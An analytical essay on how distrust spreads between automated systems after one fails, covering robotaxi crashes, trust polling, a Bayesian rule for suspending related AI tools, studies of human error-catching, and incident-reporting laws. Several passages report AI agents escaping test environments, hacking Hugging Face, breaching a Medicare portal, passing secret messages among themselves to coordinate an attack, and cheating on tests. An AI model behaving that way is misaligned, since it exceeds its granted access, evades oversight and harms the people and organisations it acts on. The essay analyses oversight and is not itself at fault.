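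A second crash makes the 2018 rise in fear harder to interpret. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) notes that a Tesla Model X crashed fatally in the same month with its Autopilot system on. AAA's figures cannot show how much of the fear came from each crash. Because the failures involved two different companies, it was reasonable for some distrust to spread to other companies' systems, although Autopilot assists a driver rather than replacing one.

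AAA's surveys asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so they can't be used to calculate a spillover ratio. Twitter data seem to provide one. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol et al., 2021) analysed over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. The share of negative tweets rose from 14% to 46% for self-driving technology, but only from 19% to 30% for Uber, whose car had killed someone. At face value, the increase in percentage points was almost three times as large for the technology as for the company.

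That comparison is misleading. Many tweets about Uber presumably concern ordinary rides, which would dilute any reaction to the crash. Sentiment software will also tend to score a tweet that merely reports a death as negative. If 37% of the later tweets about self-driving technology merely reported the death, and the rest were as negative as before, the share of negative tweets would have risen from 14% to 46% without anyone changing their mind.

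*YouTube AV 50K* (2018) found that sentiment in YouTube comments about self-driving cars also fell sharply in March 2018, then rose again within a few months. The drivers AAA surveyed, though, were still almost as afraid a year later. Sentiment in online comments may recover sooner simply because people move on to other videos.

The best evidence that some people distinguished between companies comes from Pittsburgh, where several companies were testing cars. Bike Pittsburgh's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) reports that about 60% of respondents said Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion of sharing the road with self-driving cars, while 37% said it had made their opinion more negative. In written comments, many blamed Uber and its handling of the death rather than the technology. Distinguishing between companies is sensible if the cause was careless testing, because one company's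 carelessness is weak evidence about another company's cars. A weakness in detecting pedestrians would be more likely to affect other companies' cars too.

More than half of these respondents had cycled near a self-driving car, up from 35% in the group's 2017 survey, and after Uber suspended its tests, most of the self-driving cars they encountered belonged to another company, Argo AI. They felt safer around self-driving cars than around human drivers, whereas 63% of adults in AAA's national survey said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car. Experience with Argo's cars may have limited the spread of distrust, as Bayesian reasoning suggests it should. But the 795 respondents were volunteers, about half of them members of a cycling and walking group, and people can't always report accurately what changed their minds.

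### Waymo after the Cruise crash

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

Cruise's main rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, puts Waymo's trips at under 1 million in 2023 and 4 million in 2024. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.08 million rides in California alone from July to September 2026, including 1,528,823 in September, 50% more than a year earlier. By then the service was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo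 expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

AAA's surveys show no rise in fear after the Cruise crash either. The share of drivers who were afraid was 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and the crash appears to have happened between those two surveys. The biggest rise in the series, 13 points, came between 2022 and 2023. Drivers who were already afraid in 2023 may have had little room to become more afraid.

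Waymo's growth shows that demand did not collapse, but trust may still have fallen somewhat. Waymo could have grown despite this because it was adding cars and cities, and Cruise's customers had to find another way to travel. Without the crash, Waymo might have grown faster, or more slowly because it would have had a competitor.

Ridership also depends on the service the company offers. In July and August 2026, Waymo's weekly rides in California were about 9% below June's level, and in September they rose by about 24%. Hubbard points out that the dip matches a pause in Waymo's freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended in late July. If another company's robotaxi had injured someone that June, the same dip could easily have been mistaken for distrust spreading to Waymo.

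### Why distrust and use can grow together

Most Americans have never ridden in a self-driving car, so the people whose opinions pollsters record are mostly not the people who use the service. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report on a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in one, and 24.7% said they would feel comfortable riding in one alone. (Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* gives a slightly lower share of riders for the same February.)

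Among people who had never ridden, 21% said they would be comfortable doing so, or nearly 20% of all adults. The number of people who have ridden could therefore almost quadruple without anyone becoming more trusting, though many of the willing people live far from any service. Availability isn't the only obstacle, since only 5% of 1,280 residents in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a robotaxi, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

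Use can grow while average opinion gets worse. Nearly 72% of past riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would be comfortable riding alone. Suppose the share of adults who have ridden doubles to 14%, riders stay as comfortable as they are now, and the share of everyone else who would be comfortable drops from 21% to 15%. The share of all adults who would be comfortable would then fall from about 25% to 23%.

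Past riders are probably more comfortable with driverless cars both because people who are already comfortable choose to ride and because a safe trip reassures them. A single survey cannot show how much each contributes. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while their willingness to consider it grew. This may be because some people heard about problems elsewhere while others found that they could now order a ride where they live.

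The same person can trust a system for one purpose and not for another. J.D. Power, a market-research company, found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for jobs such as picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. Use can grow in less risky jobs while general trust stays low in surveys. People can also use a system and check its output, as many software developers may do with AI tools they say they distrust.

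Distrust of driverless cars does not seem to have spread to all automated transport. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars over those years, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Their trust in driver-assistance systems also grew. Crashes may have limited these gains, but other influences must have outweighed any general loss of trust in automation.

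### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

AI assistants should offer a similar test, because OpenAI has published cases in which its agents misbehaved. It had disclosed 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

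A few weeks of polling data cannot show how far this damaged other companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC research centre, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The survey measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether opinion changed, and it asked about AI as a whole.

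Americans were also hearing a lot of other news about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention calls for a slowdown from the leaders of AI companies, President Trump's opposition to one, and arguments over data centres in the midterm campaigns. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast", a gap wide enough to suggest that politics influenced the answers, in addition to any effect of particular incidents.

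People can also think AI is developing too fast without distrusting it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night, a worry that depends on the trucks working well.

The poll also found that 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. The poll does not show that people are relying on a technology that alarms them, because 64% and 21% add up to less than 100% and the two groups may not overlap at all.

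Some surveys ask about individual products. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) found that 33.7% of US adults who had used generative AI in the previous 30 days preferred ChatGPT to any other tool, and that Google's Gemini had gained the most during the year. YouGov published these figures in August, before the Australian government knew of the breach, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. YouGov asked *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) in November, after the disclosures, but the question grouped all the companies' leaders together. None of these polls measures opinion of OpenAI and its rivals separately both before and after the news.

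Repeating the August question would show only part of the change in use. Preference shares can show people moving from ChatGPT to Gemini, but if every tool lost a fifth of its users, the shares among those who remained could stay the same. Answers to a question about AI as a whole might not change even if every ChatGPT user switched to Gemini.

Some spread of distrust from OpenAI to other companies would be reasonable, since the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested. But a company that publishes its agents' failures can look worse than one that doesn't, so people who judge by the number of reported incidents may lose trust in the wrong company. Laws that require every developer to report incidents could reduce this.

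### Separating spread from substitution

After one company's AI system fails, people may trust a rival's system less (spread), even as some of the failed company's customers switch to it (substitution). A rise in the rival's sales shows only that substitution and ordinary growth together added more sales than spread removed.

For robotaxis, a comparison between cities could separate them. Suppose company A has a serious crash and company B runs similar cars. News of the crash reaches every city, but B can pick up A's customers only where A used to operate:

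*change in B's rides where A also operated = normal growth + spread + substitution*

*change in B's rides where A never operated = normal growth + spread*

If B's rides grow by 25% in the shared cities and 4% in the others, riders switching from A added 21 percentage points to B's growth in the shared cities. If B's rides would have grown by 10% without the crash, the spread of distrust to B reduced its growth by 6 points in every city. An analyst who looked only at B's total could see healthy growth and conclude that the crash had done B no harm.

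The comparison assumes that normal growth and the reaction to the crash are the same in both kinds of city. People who live near the crash may react more strongly, and normal growth is hard to estimate for a young company. Ride counts would also not show a change in demand if B's cars were always full. Waiting times or prices would then be more informative. The Cruise crash is a poor candidate for this test because Waymo then served the public mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco, and Cruise had cars in both.

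To study assistants, researchers could follow two groups of people instead of two groups of cities. People who used only Gemini before the OpenAI disclosures had no ChatGPT work to move to it, so an unusual fall in their use of Gemini would suggest that distrust had spread. People who used both could also move work from one to the other. Asking both groups how much they trust each product, and something unrelated such as online banking, would help show whether they had become more distrustful of AI or just gloomier in general.

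Such groups can differ in other ways, so it matters whom researchers compare. YipitData (2026), which analyses emailed receipts, found that Uber trips fell by 13.8% in a year among 268 people who had taken up Waymo, and by 13.2% among 9,493 riders in the same markets who had never used Waymo. The similar declines suggest that most of the drop among Waymo users was not due to substitution.

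## Overseeing many AI systems after one has failed

When one AI system fails at work, the person responsible for a dozen of them has to decide what to do about each one, often within hours and before anyone knows the cause. Suppose the chatbot at the lawyer's firm has just invented a court case. The manager who looks after the firm's AI tools still has ten others running, including the one that translates contracts.

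If the person overseeing the tools stops trusting sound ones, the firm either loses their work or spends hours checking it, which leaves staff less time to check doubtful tools. Those hours are scarce because many AI systems already depend on people to check them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

The other mistake is to treat a shared fault as isolated. In late July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. An overseer who had decided that only OpenAI's models behaved this way would soon have been proved wrong. But the three companies' models may have no component in common.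 Breakouts may just be more frequent than people had thought, which would be a reason to watch every capable agent more closely, including those with no link to OpenAI.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents inside OpenAI left each other secret messages, that about 1,200 of them found the message board, and that 700 joined the attack. Stopping only the first agent caught could have left hundreds of others running.

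### When to suspend a second system

Suppose that 2% of AI tools have the fault that made the chatbot invent a case. As before, *c* is the chance that a shared cause has copied the chatbot's state to a second tool, B. If it has, B certainly has the fault, and if it hasn't, B's chance is the usual 2%:

*chance that B has the fault = c + (1 − c) × 2% = 2% + 98% × c*

This is what the manager should believe. What he should do also depends on the costs. A day without B costs the firm B's work, and for simplicity we can assume that this loss is the same whether or not B turns out to be faulty. If a day with a faulty B running costs *K* times as much, he should suspend B when

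*chance that B has the fault × K > 1*

If *K* is 20, he should suspend B when its chance of having the fault is above 5%, which happens when *c* is above about 3%. If *K* is 2, that chance has to be above 50%, so *c* has to be above about 49%.

| *c* | Chance that B has the fault | If a faulty tool costs 20 times as much | If it costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0% | Keep running | Keep running |
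| 0.05 | 6.9% | Suspend | Keep running |
| 0.25 | 26.5% | Suspend | Keep running |
| 0.60 | 60.8% | Suspend | Suspend |

At the lawyer's figure of 0.25, the manager might therefore stop using the translation tool for contracts, where one wrong clause can be expensive, but keep using it for holiday messages. He rarely knows *c* precisely, but when *K* is 20 he should suspend B unless he is almost sure that the two tools are unrelated. When *K* is above 50, even the usual 2% risk is too high, so the firm should not have been running B untested even before the chatbot failed.

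The assumption about what the firm loses by suspending a tool matters more when the stakes are low. If a faulty tool's work is worthless, the firm loses nothing by suspending it. The low-stakes limit then drops from 49% to about 32%, while the high-stakes limit of 3% barely changes.

With *c* at 0.05 and *K* at 20, the manager is right to switch B off even though he correctly believes it is 93% likely to be free of the fault. His trust that B lacks the fault has fallen by 4.9 points, compared with 98 points for the chatbot, so his spillover ratio for trust is 0.05. His ratio for use is 1, because he has stopped using both. A researcher who saw only the usage logs might conclude that he had overgeneralised badly.

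### A wide but brief suspension

The same reasoning can justify suspending all ten of the other tools at once. Suppose each has a 6.9% chance of having the fault, and a faulty tool does as much harm in a day as losing 20 days of one tool's work. Leaving all ten running for a day would then do harm equal to 10 × 6.9% × 20, or 13.8, lost days of work on average, while suspending them all would lose 10. Suspending them is therefore the less harmful choice, even though on average more than nine of the ten are sound and nearly all the suspensions will look needless afterwards.

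The suspension can be brief if the manager can test the tools. If a one-day test catches 90% of faulty tools and passes every sound one, a tool that passes has only a 0.7% chance of having the fault, and the manager can restart it. Without a test, he has no new information the next day, so the calculation gives the same answer and the suspension continues. He may also be able to keep a tool running but hold back its output until the test is done, which would save some of the work.

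OpenAI used a limited suspension of this kind in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing some internal work with the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI gave Astra's own abilities as the reason, so this isn't an example of distrust spreading from one model to another.

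### Systems that are safe only together

System-wide distrust leads to the right action when a process depends on every part, as in the processing plant that Lopez and colleagues describe. Suppose a plant is safe only when all ten of its independent parts work, and each part works 99% of the time. The plant is then safe about 90% of the time. If one part's reliability drops to 60%, the plant is safe only about 55% of the time, and the operator should stop relying on the plant even though the other nine parts are as reliable as before.

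In a chain of AI tools, one might extract dates from contracts, another calculate the deadlines, and a third put them in the lawyers' calendars. If the first starts misreading dates, the manager should stop the whole chain, because correct arithmetic on a wrong date gives a wrong deadline. But he has no new reason to doubt the other two tools, so he can restart them once he has replaced the first. A manager who came to distrust all three would also stop the chain, but would probably keep rechecking the arithmetic after replacing the first tool.

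Suspending a tool that catches another tool's mistakes removes a safeguard. This makes suspension more harmful and lowers *K*, so the manager needs stronger evidence of a shared fault before suspending it.

### Practices for overseeing several systems

Four practices follow from the findings so far: keeping separate records, listing what systems share, including that information in incident notices, and retesting before restoring trust. Researchers have tested parts of the advice on records and notices. The rest is inference from the Bayesian calculation and from studies of how AI systems fail.

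The manager should keep a separate record for each tool and each kind of task. In the drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues, accuracy figures and feedback helped students rate the faulty drone below the others, but the students still lost some trust in the sound ones. Experienced staff seem to keep such records in their heads. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed railway signallers who used software that sets train routes. All of them agreed that it performed well when trains were running normally, but they strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. They still kept it on, and the researchers suggest that signallers learn when they can trust it and take over when they can't.

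Keeping separate records takes a lot of work, however. To be 95% confident that a tool is wrong less than 2% of the time, someone has to check about 150 of its answers and find no errors. For eleven tools with five kinds of task each, that is more than 8,000 checks. A sensible compromise would be to keep detailed records for the tasks where errors do the most harm, and to use evidence from related tasks for the rest.

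It is also worth recording how much human review each system needs, because systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

People may not use published figures to tell systems apart. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who were told an aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who were not, but whether the rate was high or low made no difference when overall reliability was equal. Anyone who publishes such figures should check whether they change which system people choose to review.

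The list of what systems share should include base models and their versions, suppliers, standing instructions, and any workspace where agents can read one another's output. It is meant to improve the manager's estimate of *c* before a failure, when he has time to ask. Suppliers may not tell him about every link. Kim and Garg's team found two models with no publicly stated link that gave the same wrong answer almost every time. He could look for hidden links by giving all his tools the same test questions and comparing their mistakes. No experiment has tested whether such a list changes what overseers do.

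An incident notice should name the part that the failed system shares with others. The manager might write that the fault came from the June version of a certain base model, that the research chatbot and the email assistant both use it, and that the translation tool does not. In the closest test of this, Longoni and colleagues told people that different contractors had trained each state's algorithms, and people generalised less from one state's algorithm to another's. That experiment tested only the reassuring part of the message, that the other systems are separate. It is still an inference that naming a shared model would make people suitably more suspicious of the other tools that use it.

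Retesting should target the particular fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of people working with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote a program to add up a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor trying a cancelled charge necessarily revealed the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it at once, because the total should have been zero.

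Tests designed to provoke a fault can require far fewer checks than monitoring ordinary use. Suppose B has a 26.5% chance of having the chatbot's fault, and the manager wants to bring that below 5% before restarting B. If a faulty tool fails 30% of these tests, six clean results are enough. If he relied on ordinary use instead, and the fault appeared in only 1% of a faulty tool's uses, he would need about 190 clean results, and someone would have to check each one.

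### How well people catch AI errors

Organisations often respond to an AI failure by promising that a person will check the results. In the scenario study by Longoni and colleagues, this promise reassured participants even though they didn't know how often the official doing the checking caught mistakes, so a careless official would presumably have reassured them as much as a careful one.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people catch the coding agent's mistakes. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with the agent's help. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a hidden fault but passed the checks. The instructions explained that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

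Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. They were slightly less confident when they missed a fault than when they fixed one, but in 34 of the 43 misses they still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who asked reviewers how confident they were would therefore learn little about whether they had caught the errors.

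Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of the extra effort was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. When they looked into risks that arose from the task's requirements, they fixed 26 of 40 faults, compared with 2 of 31 otherwise. Part of that gap probably reflects skill, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

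Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. They checked about as often as before, but their checks revealed more and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without results. The finding modestly supports telling reviewers what they have missed.

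In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, the extra care that follows the chatbot's invented case may fade after the next correct answer. The study used a single agent, so it can't show whether the care would extend to a different tool.

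The students with one faulty drone checked more labels and still made more mistakes. A manager whose staff check everything after a failure should therefore not assume that they are catching more faults.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers' oversight began before an agent did any work, when they set limits on it and planned the task with it, and continued with monitoring and a final review. Because agent-written code is hard to review, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although every hidden fault in the Python experiment passed its tests.

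Adding a person can also make an arrangement worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm's risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate, and another study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Both studies used older systems, but in each a person had the final say, as in the arrangement that reassured Longoni and colleagues' participants.

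*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives three conditions for effective oversight: the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions work. A promise of human review does not by itself meet any of these conditions. If a tool makes a hidden error in 10% of tasks and reviewers fix 39% of those errors, as in the Python experiment, about 6% of tasks still end with an error. A firm could estimate the share its own reviewers fix by planting known faults in a sample of work and counting how many they correct. Publishing that figure would give customers a better basis for trust than a promise of oversight, though nobody has tested how they would respond.

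AI systems can also share a reviewer. If the person who missed the invented case also checks the translations, the miss is a reason to doubt both tools' final output, even if the tools have nothing else in common. The manager would then do better to retest the reviewer than to suspend the translation tool.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have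 to identify other models or products that share the cause.

California's first AI safety law does not require developers to report many failures that could justify distrust of other systems. It requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though it encourages them for other models, and it defines critical incidents narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face serious enough to require a report. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concludes that three of the law's four categories of incident did not apply to the attack. The fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, might have applied.

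New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It uses the same four categories and requires the same four pieces of information, but gives developers 72 hours to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement listing their addresses, contacts and major owners, but they do not have to list the products that other companies have built on their models.

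Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries may show that a type of failure is becoming more common, but managers cannot use them to find out whether their own tools are involved.

California may widen incident reporting and give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations for both in November 2026, but they are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Adding a line about shared models and suppliers to the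 report form would be a small change that would help officials decide whether a shutdown should cover more than one product.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but not the tendency to reject a sound system because another has failed. It also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, which could help with both problems.

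These rules do not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 25 of the same Act comes closest to a rule on shared components. It requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information they will give it. The provider does not have to tell customers which other products contain the same part. Most translation tools and legal chatbots used inside a law firm are unlikely to count as high-risk. If the manager wants to know whether two of his tools use the same model, he will probably have to ask both suppliers and write the answer into their contracts.
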